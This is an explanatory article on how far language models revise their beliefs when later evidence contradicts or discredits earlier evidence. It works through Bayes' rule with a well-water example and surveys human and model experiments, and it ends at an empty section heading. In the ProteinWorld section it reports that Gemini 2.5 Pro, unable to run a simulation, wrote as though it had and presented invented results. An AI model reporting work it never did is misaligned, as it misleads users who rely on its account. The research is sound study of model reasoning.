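# Do language models update proportionally when later evidence contradicts earlier evidence?

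## What a proportional update is and how it is measured

Belief updating is the revision of a judgement in response to new information. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do this whenever a user follows one document with another or corrects something from earlier in the conversation. Probability theory specifies exactly how far a judgement should move. Psychologists have compared people's updates with that standard since the 1960s, and researchers now do the same with language models. Updating is harder when later information contradicts or discredits what came before, because the reader must work out how much of an earlier conclusion to give up.

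A household sends a sample of its well water to a laboratory, which reports too much lead. A week later, the laboratory writes that staff mixed up some of that day's vials and cannot tell which ones. The household should now worry less than it did, but it has no reason to think the water is clean, because the mix-up only makes the first result less reliable. Someone who pastes both letters into a chatbot and asks whether the water is safe needs an answer between full trust in the first result and assurance that the water is clean. A few assumptions are enough to calculate where that answer should fall.

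### Bayes' rule in odds

Suppose that half the wells in the district contain too much lead, and that the laboratory gets nine results in ten right, for bad wells and good wells alike. The claim at issue is that this well has too much lead. Its *prior*, meaning its probability before the household takes a piece of evidence into account, is 0.50. Odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so the prior odds are 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The laboratory reports lead for 90% of bad wells and 10% of good ones, which gives its report a ratio of 9. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

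$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The posterior odds are 9, and the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, is 0.90.

The household then tests the well with a home kit that is right three times in four, and the kit shows no excess lead. The kit gives this result for 25% of wells with excess lead and 75% of wells without it, a ratio of 1/3. The 0.90 from the laboratory's report is the new prior, so the odds of excess lead fall from 9:1 to 3:1 and the probability falls to 0.75. The two results conflict, but the household should still think excess lead more likely than not, because the laboratory's test is more accurate than the kit.

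Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log \text{posterior odds} = \log \text{prior odds} + \log \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A *proportional update* is a change in log odds equal to the logarithm of the evidence's likelihood ratio. In natural logarithms, the household's log odds start at 0, rise by 2.20 after the laboratory's result and fall by 1.10 after the kit's. The kit's result should lower log odds by 1.10 whatever the starting belief, but the change in percentage points varies. It should take 25 points off a belief of 0.50, 15 off a belief of 0.90 and only 2 off a belief of 0.99. Anyone scoring in percentage points would therefore wrongly judge that a reader who updated correctly from 0.99 had been stubborn.

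The *update slope* is the observed change in log odds per unit of warranted change. A slope of 1 is proportional, a slope below 1 is under-updating and a slope above 1 is over-updating. For a household that stands at 0.90 when it reads the kit, the possibilities look like this:

| Update slope | Change in log odds | Probability after the kit's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | 0.84 |
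| 1 | −1.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −2.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −3.30 | 0.25 |

At a slope of 3, the household ends up with exactly the belief it would have held if it had seen only the kit's result.

An experimenter cannot work out the slope from the final probability alone. A household that moves half as far as it should at both steps finishes at 0.63, and so does one that moves as far as it should on the laboratory's report and then one and a half times as far as it should on the kit. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to measure the belief both before and after the second piece of evidence.

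### Evidence against the claim, evidence against the source

The kit's result is *contrary evidence*, which counts against the claim itself. The laboratory's letter about the vials is *undercutting evidence*, which cancels support from an earlier source without counting against the claim.

If there is no kit result and the laboratory establishes for certain that it tested a vial from another well, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the right answer goes back to 0.50. When the kit's result was the only new evidence, that same answer counted as over-updating by a factor of two. Whether 0.50 is an overreaction therefore depends on the kind of evidence that led to it.

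In the original story the laboratory does not know which vials it mixed up. Say there is an even chance that the result is pure noise, a reading from a random well in the district. Half the district's wells are bad, so a random vial tests positive half the time whatever the state of the household's own water. The probability of a positive report is then

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

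if the household's well is bad, and

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

if it is good. The ratio has dropped from 9 to 7/3, and the answer is 0.70. The tempting shortcut of halving the report's log likelihood ratio would give 0.75, which is too high. The type of fault matters as well. Had the worry been an instrument that reads high on everything, an even chance of that fault would bring the answer down to 0.63.

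Real corrections often withdraw earlier evidence and add new evidence at the same time. If the laboratory withdraws its report completely and the household also has the kit's result, only the kit's result remains and the answer is 0.25.

In *supersession*, the earlier report was correct, but the fact has since changed. For example, the household replaces an old lead pipe and sends in a new sample, and the laboratory finds no lead. Assuming the laboratory did its job, the newer report should entirely replace the older one for a question about today's water, and choosing a value between the two would be an error. The old report is still just as good as evidence of what the family drank last year.

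If a test shows a model only two conflicting documents, no particular size of update is correct, because the test doesn't indicate how reliable each source is, whether one depends on the other, or whether the fact could have changed in between.

### When order should matter

If the household uses the kit first, its belief falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and then rises to 0.75 when the laboratory reports. The final belief is the same as before because multiplication gives the same product in any order. The same is true of undercutting evidence. A reader who learns about the mixed-up vials before seeing the lead result should discount that result exactly as much as one who learns about them afterwards. An *order effect* occurs when the same evidence leads to a different conclusion if it is presented in a different order. Psychologists call this *primacy* when the conclusion leans towards the evidence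 that came first and *recency* when it leans towards the evidence that came last.

The rule holds for independent evidence about a fixed fact, and an order effect is an error only under those conditions. When facts change, it matters when each statement was true, so a newer report should prevail over an older one even if it is printed first. Sources can also depend on each other, and a second laboratory that read the first one's findings before writing its own adds less evidence than one that hadn't seen them. Position can itself be informative, as when a user's later chat message corrects an earlier one. Experimenters who shuffle documents to look for order effects in models therefore have to remove dates and cross-references, or supply the dates and ask for the current state of affairs.

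### Where the earlier evidence sits

The earlier evidence may come from a language model's training data. The knowledge a model can state without being given a document is called its *parametric knowledge*. Experimenters rarely know what evidence the training data contained or how good it was, so it is hard to determine how much the model should update when later evidence contradicts it.

The earlier evidence may instead be in the *context*, which is all the text the model can read when it answers. Experimenters can control that text completely, so they can state how reliable each source is and swap two documents while holding everything else fixed.

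The model's earlier reply also becomes part of the context once a conversation continues. A reply that only restates the laboratory's finding adds no evidence, so it should carry no weight. A model that treated its reply as a second, independent report with a ratio of 9 would carry odds of 81 into the next step, and after the kit's result it would be at 0.96 instead of the correct 0.75. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving models accumulating evidence. In one condition, each question comes in a fresh prompt that contains all the evidence so far. In the other, the evidence arrives turn by turn in a conversation, and the model's earlier replies stay in view. Because the evidence is identical, any difference in the model's beliefs between the two conditions is due to the form of delivery.

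### Reading a belief out of a model

Measuring a slope takes two quantities, the change that the evidence warranted and the change that occurred. Coin and urn problems supply the warranted change by calculation. For ordinary language there is usually no such calculation, and Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took it from the model itself. One of their examples concerns a speaker whose favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They record how probable the model finds each name after some introductory conversation. They then record how probable it finds a remark about liking "social observers" if the speaker favours one author or the other, and finally how probable it finds each name once the remark is in the text. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities for the remark is the expected update:

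$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

where $x$ is the remark and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two authors. The observed update is the change in the log of the ratio between the names:

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

If the model is consistent, its actual update equals the update implied by its own view of the evidence, and the slope of the first against the second is 1. The headline measure is the correlation between them, which is a weaker test. A model that always updated by exactly a third of the right amount would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.33. The method also doesn't check whether the model's view of the evidence is reasonable, so a model with absurd ideas about Austen's readers could pass.

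Updates of the wrong size can be detected without knowing any likelihood ratio. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, do this for betting and financial markets. They add up the squared changes in a belief over time and compare the total with the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. The two are equal on average for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a household begins at 0.50 and eventually learns the truth about its well, so its uncertainty falls by 0.25. If it correctly moves to 0.90 or 0.10 after the laboratory's report, its squared changes average 0.16 at that step and 0.09 when it learns the truth, for a total of 0.25. If it moves only to 0.75 or 0.25, the total averages 0.175. Too little movement suggests under-updating and too much suggests over-updating, but the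 comparison needs many cases and cannot show that a single update was the wrong size.

The *readout* is the way an experimenter measures a model's belief. The most direct readout is token probabilities. A model generates text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so an experimenter who has access to these probabilities can compare those of "yes" and "no". Samanta and colleagues ask multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the option letters, rotating which outcome goes with which letter because models tend to favour certain positions. Token probabilities are fine-grained, but they are probabilities of words, and Imran and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether they match the beliefs a model would act on. They are even harder to interpret as beliefs in a *reasoning mode*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps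 before it answers, because those steps may already have settled which word comes next.

Any chatbot can state an estimate, such as "75%". Rounding makes these estimates less accurate, especially near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can be a large difference in log odds. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999, for example, is larger in log odds than the entire update that the laboratory's report should cause.

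The model's chosen answer is the coarsest measure of an update. In the well example, the correct update from 0.90 to 0.75 doesn't change the answer. A model that says "yes, too much lead" before and after the kit's result may have updated perfectly or ignored the kit, and a benchmark that rewards changed answers would mark the perfect update as a failure. Chosen answers are informative when the evidence should move the belief past 0.50, as when later evidence supersedes earlier evidence for good reason.

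Two studies of the same model can report different slopes because one uses the percentage the model states and the other uses its token probabilities. Research on people has long had a similar problem. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that logically equivalent ways of eliciting a choice produce systematically different responses.

### What the experiments borrow from research on people

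Many tests of models derive from a task that Ward Edwards and his students used in the 1960s. An experimenter shows a participant two bags of poker chips, one mostly red and one mostly blue, then picks a bag at random and draws chips from it. The participant estimates the probability that it is the mostly red bag. In one of Edwards's examples, the bags are 70% red and 70% blue, and twelve draws give eight red chips and four blue. The correct answer is 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%, which is an update slope of between 0.25 and 0.41.

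Edwards named this *conservatism*. *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, online edition 2013) reports that people's opinions change in an orderly way and roughly in proportion to the Bayesian figure, but that it takes "two to five observations" to change an opinion as much as one should. Edwards attributed most of this shortfall to people failing to combine the evidence from several chips, even though they understand what each chip means. Some of the shortfall may be sensible, because a participant who doubts that the draws are random should change their opinion less.

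Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, pooled the later experiments of this type and found an average slope of 0.20 when participants saw all the evidence at once, or 0.38 in the studies that paid for accuracy. After a single draw, the averages were much closer to proportional, at 0.70 and 0.86, which fits Edwards's diagnosis. People also updated more proportionally when the evidence arrived in stages than when it arrived all at once. In a recent experiment with gradually accumulating evidence, Sarnoff found that participants process signals in aggregate and do not rely only on their current belief as a summary of what they saw earlier. This is another reason to compare a single prompt with a conversation when testing a model.

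Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992, online edition 2012), argued that people respond mainly to the *strength* of evidence (how extreme it looks) and adjust too little for its *weight* (how much of it there is or how credible it is). An earlier experiment by Kahneman and Tversky shows this pattern clearly. Participants saw samples of 6, 12 or 60 cards from one of two decks, which had the same two markings in opposite two-to-one ratios. Two thirds of the cards in each sample favoured the same deck, so the correct probability that the sample came from that deck was 80% for 6 cards, 94% for 12 and 99.9999% for 60. The typical participant said about 70% every time. Griffin and Tversky also reported that people over-update on samples of three and five, but this finding has held up less well. Benjamin notes that most experiments with such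 small samples do not find it, and that a replication with fuller financial incentives found under-updating at every sample size once the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk.

People reliably over-update when each piece of evidence is weak enough. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 participants a single card from one of two decks and varied how lopsided the decks were. Participants updated too much when the likelihood ratio was below 1.5, a range that earlier studies had hardly tested, and too little on stronger cards. They treated the weakest cards as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way to update but only roughly how far, so they drift towards a moderate update. A single slope may therefore not describe how a person or model updates, and a test with only strong evidence could find under-updating in a reader who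 overreacts to weak evidence.

Different biases can also produce the same slope. Economists commonly fit two weights, one on the new evidence and one on the prior, and call a weight below 1 on the prior *base-rate neglect*. If the household at 0.90 counts the kit correctly but keeps only half of its earlier log odds, it lands on 0.50. It would land there too if it kept its full prior but treated the kit as twice as strong as it is. Starting from an even prior, the household that halves its log odds would look perfectly proportional. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, makes the matching point about conservatism, that a belief that moves too little does not by itself show whether the person overweights the prior or underweights the evidence. Varying the prior while holding the evidence fixed can separate the weights. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*,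 ran a new urn experiment and found both excessive weight on new evidence and base-rate neglect when his statistical model included only those two biases. When he added others, such as reading too much into streaks, only base-rate neglect remained in the group as a whole, though individuals differed a great deal.

The usual reference for conflicting evidence is Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. As described in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), people start from their current belief and adjust it with each new item. The stronger the belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. In a simple version, a positive item closes half the distance to certainty and a negative item removes half of the current belief. Starting from 0.50, positive then negative evidence leads to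 0.75 and then 0.38, while negative then positive leads to 0.25 and then 0.63. The later item has more influence, an effect called recency. Two positive items of different strength give the same result in either order, so the model predicts recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for evidence that all points one way. Accounting researchers studied this early because auditors collect evidence piece by piece, as in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990). *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with mixed evidence, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value. It persisted even in participants who had received training meant to help them understand the task.

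## Tests with a calculable right answer

The household's correct answers were easy to calculate because the example stated how often the laboratory and the home kit are wrong. Researchers can test a language model in the same way. They choose the process that produces the evidence, such as a coin with a fixed bias, and show the model observations from that process. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after each observation, so the researchers can check the model's belief against it.

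Most of these tests use coin tosses. The model has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and it starts with no reason to prefer one rate over another. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the possible rates follow a Beta distribution, a curve that becomes narrower as tosses accumulate. Its mean is the probability of heads on the next toss:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The even starting belief acts like one extra head and one extra tail, so three heads in four tosses give an estimated probability of heads of 0.67, and 75 heads in 100 tosses give 0.75. The order of the tosses does not affect the estimate.

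### Early tests

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) used a task similar to Edwards's poker-chip task. The prompt describes a wheel of fortune that picks one of two urns (the prior) and the mix of coloured balls in each urn (the likelihoods). The model then sees one ball and estimates which urn it came from. Seven well-known models of the time, including GPT-4, all gave the prior much more weight than the evidence from the ball. Prompts that asked for intermediate steps improved the models' probabilistic reasoning.

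A year later, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable verdict in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They measured the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails" after phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads before it was shown any tosses. Telling the models how often the coin landed heads had little effect, especially on models without instruction training, which stayed at roughly 60% to 80% heads whatever figure the prompt gave. Showing them actual tosses did change their predictions. Three tosses helped a good deal, though even 100 did not bring the models all the way to the right figure. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the updates were broadly Bayesian and that most of the error came from poor starting beliefs.

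Their test with contradictory evidence doesn't fit that conclusion as well. They showed models 50 tosses from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 with a 25% chance of heads. To match the models' predictions, they had to make their Bayesian reader discount older tosses. With each new toss, the reader multiplies its earlier counts of heads and tails by a factor $\gamma$ before adding the new result. A factor of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating. The fitted factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. A reader with factor $\gamma$ never holds more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ tosses' worth of evidence, which is between 1.4 and 11 tosses here. By the end of the sequence, the first 50 tosses have almost no effect on such a reader's prediction, so it gives heads a probability of around 0.25, while a reader that assumes a single unchanging coin would give about 0.50.

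"I flipped a coin" suggests one coin throughout, and on that reading the models over-updated heavily, though forgetting earlier tosses would be sensible if somebody might have swapped the coin. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the switch halfway through with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, a rough measure of its size) and found the same recency effect, with the last 50 tosses counting far more than the first 50.

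### Small models in the middle, large ones at the extremes

The coin task in *BayesBench* tracks a model's belief over 100 tosses. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024 and none with a reasoning mode. The coins landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. At each step, the researchers gave the model the running totals, so it did not need to count, and had it predict the next toss by choosing between two letters. They used the probabilities it assigned to the letters as the measure of its belief.

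Nearly all the models shifted their estimates in the right direction, and the larger ones separated the three coins more clearly. Small models often stayed too close to 0.50, while large models frequently moved towards 0 or 1 when the correct figure was far from both.

The question may have caused some of this overshooting. A person who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and has to predict the next toss, should say heads every time. A model that did the same would put nearly all its probability on one letter, and the test would record a large error even if the model's estimate of the coin were perfect. Li and colleagues treat a similar one-letter answer as a decision and measure beliefs with other questions. This effect less easily explains why the small models' probabilities stayed near the middle.

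The way the tosses were split into messages also affected accuracy, mostly for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by 26 percentage points on average when tosses arrived one per message, 15 points when they came in batches of ten, and 18 points when a single message held all 100. The replies between messages were only the word "Noted", so the model cannot have been counting its own earlier estimates as new evidence. Samanta and colleagues attribute the effect to splitting very short items across many turns.

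The coin task combines inferring a hidden cause with predicting from it, and a second task tests the two steps separately. The model sees 50 ratings from an unknown viewer who belongs to one of four types, such as fans of dark thrillers or of family films. The prompt gives each type's average rating for every film in the sequence, with labels in place of titles so that the model can't rely on knowledge of cinema. The model must identify the viewer's type and predict how the viewer would rate one more film. Samanta and colleagues compare both answers with the Bayesian posterior on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

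| Model | Distance from correct belief about viewer type | Distance from correct rating forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type but worse at forecasting the rating. Part of the gap between their forecasts and the Bayesian ones is unavoidable, because the Bayesian calculation uses the full spread of each type's ratings and the models are given only averages. Every model has that handicap, so something else must make the forecasts worse with size, probably overconfidence. A model that puts almost all its probability on one star rating ends up far from a forecast that is properly spread out. Telling a model which type it had just inferred improved the forecasts of some models, but only modestly and unevenly.

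*BayesBench* shows a similar gap in a medical task that has no exact posterior. Simulated patients exaggerate or play down their symptoms. The strongest models came to assign about 80% probability to the correct communication style, but their error in judging the case's urgency barely fell as the conversation went on.

### How many observations a belief is worth

A model can make a correct prediction and still update badly on new evidence. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a probability of 0.50 for heads on the next toss. If that toss is a head, the probability should rise to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

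Li and colleagues measure this difference as *belief weight*, the number of new observations that a current prediction is worth. They show a model old evidence with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, add $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads, and ask for a prediction. Repeating this with different proportions lets them fit a line,

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

in which $a$ is the influence that the old evidence still has and $S$ is the influence of the new evidence. The weight is

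$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For a Bayesian reader with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so the weight is 64. In general, the weight should equal the number of old observations. A model with a lower weight over-updates on new evidence, and one with a higher weight under-updates.

Now suppose the new evidence contradicts the old. A coin lands heads in 48 of 64 tosses, which is 75%, and then in only 4 of the next 16, which is 25%. There are now 52 heads in 80 tosses, so the correct prediction is 53/82, or about 0.65. If a reader gives the first 64 tosses a weight of $w$ and does everything else correctly, the prediction is

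$$\frac{1 + 0.75w + 4}{2 + w + 16}$$

| Weight given to the first 64 tosses | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| 53 | 0.63 |
| 64 (correct) | 0.65 |
| 151 | 0.70 |

A reader with a weight of 9, or any weight below 16, now expects tails, although nearly two thirds of all the tosses were heads. A weight of 151 seems harmless by comparison only because there are so few new tosses. After 64 contrary tosses, the correct prediction is 0.50, but a reader with a weight of 151 would still predict 0.60.

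These weights are the extremes that Li and colleagues found in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, all answering without reasoning. They presented the 64 tosses either as a record of every outcome or as a summary that gave only the numbers of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin. The nine models gave the record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. Models also weighted the same evidence differently when asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses than when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, although the two questions have the same correct answer. The table gives the results for five of the larger models.

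| Model | Record, 100-toss question | Summary, 100-toss question | Record, next-toss question | Summary, next-toss question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The same model can thus update too little or too much on the same 64 tosses, depending on the prompt's format and question. Under the next-toss question, the three largest models give records and summaries about the same weight, but that weight is only about half of what it should be, or less. Their predictions kept too little of the old proportion's influence (50% to 65%, when 78% was correct) and responded too strongly to the new tosses (with a slope of 0.32 to 0.38, when 0.20 was correct).

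Some of these figures are averages over very different answers. On the 100-toss question, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion unchanged in 74% of its answers. In other answers it pooled the two sets of counts or followed the new tosses. The weight of 100 is an average over all of these and may not describe any individual answer.

### Layout, readout and source

The position of a line break can determine whether a model over-updates or under-updates. When Li and colleagues put the 16 new tosses on a separate line, the next-toss token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B responded with slopes of 0.36, 0.71 and 0.76. The correct slope was 0.20, so all three models overreacted. When they added the same tosses to the end of the original line, the slopes fell to 0.00, 0.08 and 0.18. Stating new tosses as a count instead of writing them out roughly doubled their effect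 on the models' numerical estimates.

Results also depend on how the model's estimate is measured. Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities followed the proportion of heads in a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74, but barely changed with a rate stated in the prompt (0.01). When the model gave a numerical estimate instead, that estimate followed the stated rate almost perfectly (0.99) and barely changed with the record (0.02). This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues, who used token probabilities, found that a stated bias had so little effect on models.

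Researchers can also use stated rates to test how models treat a source that later evidence discredits. Li and colleagues tell the model that a source has been accurate in 95% of its past reports and that the source puts the probability of heads at, say, 0.75. If the source is either right or uninformative, a Bayesian reader starts with a prediction of 0.74, almost the same as the reader who saw 48 heads in 64 tosses. Both readers then see 4 heads in 16 tosses. This result is about 1,700 times more probable if the source is uninformative than if it is right, so the odds that the source is right fall from 19:1 to about 1:90, and the first reader's prediction drops to 0.28. The reader with the 64-toss record should drop only to 0.65. A Bayesian reader should gradually revise a prediction based on a long record as contrary evidence accumulates, but should keep relying on a single report until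 the evidence makes it implausible, and then almost entirely disregard it.

Of the six models that Li and colleagues tested in detail, only Qwen3-32B showed both parts of the correct pattern. It gave an unreliable source less weight from the start, and it dropped that source's figure more readily once the tosses contradicted it. Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Under the 100-toss question, it did not change the stated rate after 16 new tosses, whether the source was reliable or unreliable.

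### A belief without evidence behind it

Li and colleagues suggest that models answering directly recover the weight of a belief each time by rereading the text, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. To test this, they created a belief with no text behind it by *steering* the models, which means altering their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They took the average difference between activations after records with 75% heads and after records with 25% heads, and added it once to the activations for another record of 16 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this shifted the prediction about as much as a real difference in the tosses would have.

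After 16 further tosses, at most 12% of the artificial shift in belief remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, whereas the effect of a real difference in the record remained at 42% and 43%. A Bayesian reader would keep 53%. A neutral passage of the same length about a town library left the artificial shift in place, so the tosses must have removed most of it, not simply the extra text. Two models are a weak basis for a theory, however, and a third, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the artificial belief at least as well as a natural one. This might be because most of its layers carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of attending to every word, but it is also a newer model, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

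A further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B supports the rereading account. Li and colleagues hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from all the text after the record. The record's influence on the current prediction fell to 34% of its former size, and the weight fell to 29%. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, but this did not preserve the weight of the first 48.

### What written reasoning changes

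If models misjudge the weight of evidence because they keep no count, writing the count down should help. Li and colleagues found that three models weighted the evidence more accurately when allowed to reason before answering the next-toss question. When the models answered directly, they treated the 64-toss record as if it contained 17 to 30 tosses and the summary as if it covered 16 to 107. With reasoning, they treated both as 58 to 67 tosses. In the contradictory case above, weights in that range give a prediction between 0.64 and 0.65.

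In 94% to 99% of the reasoning texts, the models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a single proportion. They were less accurate when they had to count the tosses themselves, and their final answer matched the true totals in only 64% to 79% of cases after a 64-toss record, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that affected the result, its answer followed the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. Processing 64 recorded tosses and 16 new ones also took many tokens, with a median of between about 1,900 and 11,000.

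More recent commercial models do well on this task with little or no visible reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 64, while GPT-6 Sol was close on the record at 67 to 72 but gave the summary only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both a weight of 66. Nobody outside the companies can see what computation precedes these replies, so it is unclear whether the models have learned to keep count or do the arithmetic without showing it.

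Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar benefit from reasoning on problems with more than one unknown. Before testing updating, they checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. When they asked about related events in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule tested. When they asked within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B's in one of 30. They therefore put the prior, the evidence and the question in the same chat for the updating tests.

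One of these tests is the game 20 Questions. The model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and after each answer it judges how well every candidate fits all the answers so far. There is no official probability that a given animal "swims", so Filbry and colleagues, like Imran and colleagues, take the likelihoods from the model itself, in this case from its judgements about single questions.

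The other test, ProteinWorld, has a fully specified answer. Each world contains eight invented proteins with eight measurable properties, and the prompt gives the prior and all the probability distributions. The model picks one of six experiments, sees the result, states a probability for each protein and repeats. Filbry and colleagues compare these probabilities with the exact posterior. They also compare the model's progress with that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments, to measure how much bad updating hinders the model.

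Without reasoning, all five models tested drifted far from the correct posterior within a few experiments in both games. By the end, they assigned the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal agent did.

A smaller example with four proteins shows the typical error of the better models. An experiment gives a reading that is about 29 times more probable for the first protein than for the second and practically impossible for the other two. With equal priors, the first two proteins should end up with probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave them 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly and ruled out the right two, but its update slope between the remaining two was only about 0.17. With reasoning, the same model calculated the density of the reading for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and gave the correct probabilities.

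In the version of ProteinWorld whose posterior has an exact formula, the reasoning models were generally close to correct however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors were arithmetic slips or answers cut off by the length limit. They also tended to recheck a correct result for thousands of tokens. In 20 Questions the improvement was large but less complete, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. Earlier researchers had tried to force correct updates by fine-tuning models or by having outside software handle the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues argue that reasoning may now make such software unnecessary.

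### Posteriors without a formula

Reasoning was not enough for a harder version of ProteinWorld, in which the properties depend on one another in complicated ways and the likelihood of a result is an integral that can't be solved by hand. The usual approach is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random cases and averages them. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, but it wrote as though it had and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average properties and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer. The table shows one case with two experimental results.

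| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The zeros in the fourth column are serious errors because updating by Bayes' rule can never raise them, however strongly later evidence favours Luminase or Somatoplexin. Odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Not every model invented a simulation. Gemma-4-31B noticed that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code matched the ideal agent across the full set of hard worlds.

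### Where the arithmetic stops helping

In most of these tests, the prompt states the likelihoods or the model can find them by counting, so written reasoning helps because only arithmetic remains. It helps less when a model has to decide what a piece of evidence means, as with the stated rates in Li and colleagues' experiments. Given a source's track record and some tosses, the three reasoning models chose different rules. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, as a Bayesian would. Qwen3.8-27B usually ignored the source and used only the tosses, which gives nearly the right answer when the two differ greatly. In 47% of cases, Qwen3.5-122B averaged the stated and observed rates, weighting the stated rate by the source's past accuracy. When the source states a rate of 0.75 and 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, this average is about 0.73 even if calculated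 correctly, while the correct answer is 0.28.

The new evidence in the coin tests is also always contrary or supporting, and never undercutting. The model is never told, for example, that the first 64 tosses came from a different coin. The right answer would be just as easy to calculate in that case, because discarding those tosses leaves 16, which give a prediction of 5/18, or 0.28. Corrections in ordinary prose seldom make it so clear how much of the earlier evidence to discard. After reading the laboratory's letter about mixed-up vials, even a model that can do the calculation perfectly needs a sensible estimate of how likely it is that the mix-up affected this particular sample.

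## Tests of a model against its own probabilities

Most documents that people give to a chatbot come without an error rate, so nobody can calculate what the model should believe after reading them. Researchers can still check whether a model's successive beliefs are consistent with each other. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule should never expect the next piece of evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average. If they did, they would have a reason to change their belief now.

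### Why the next update should average zero

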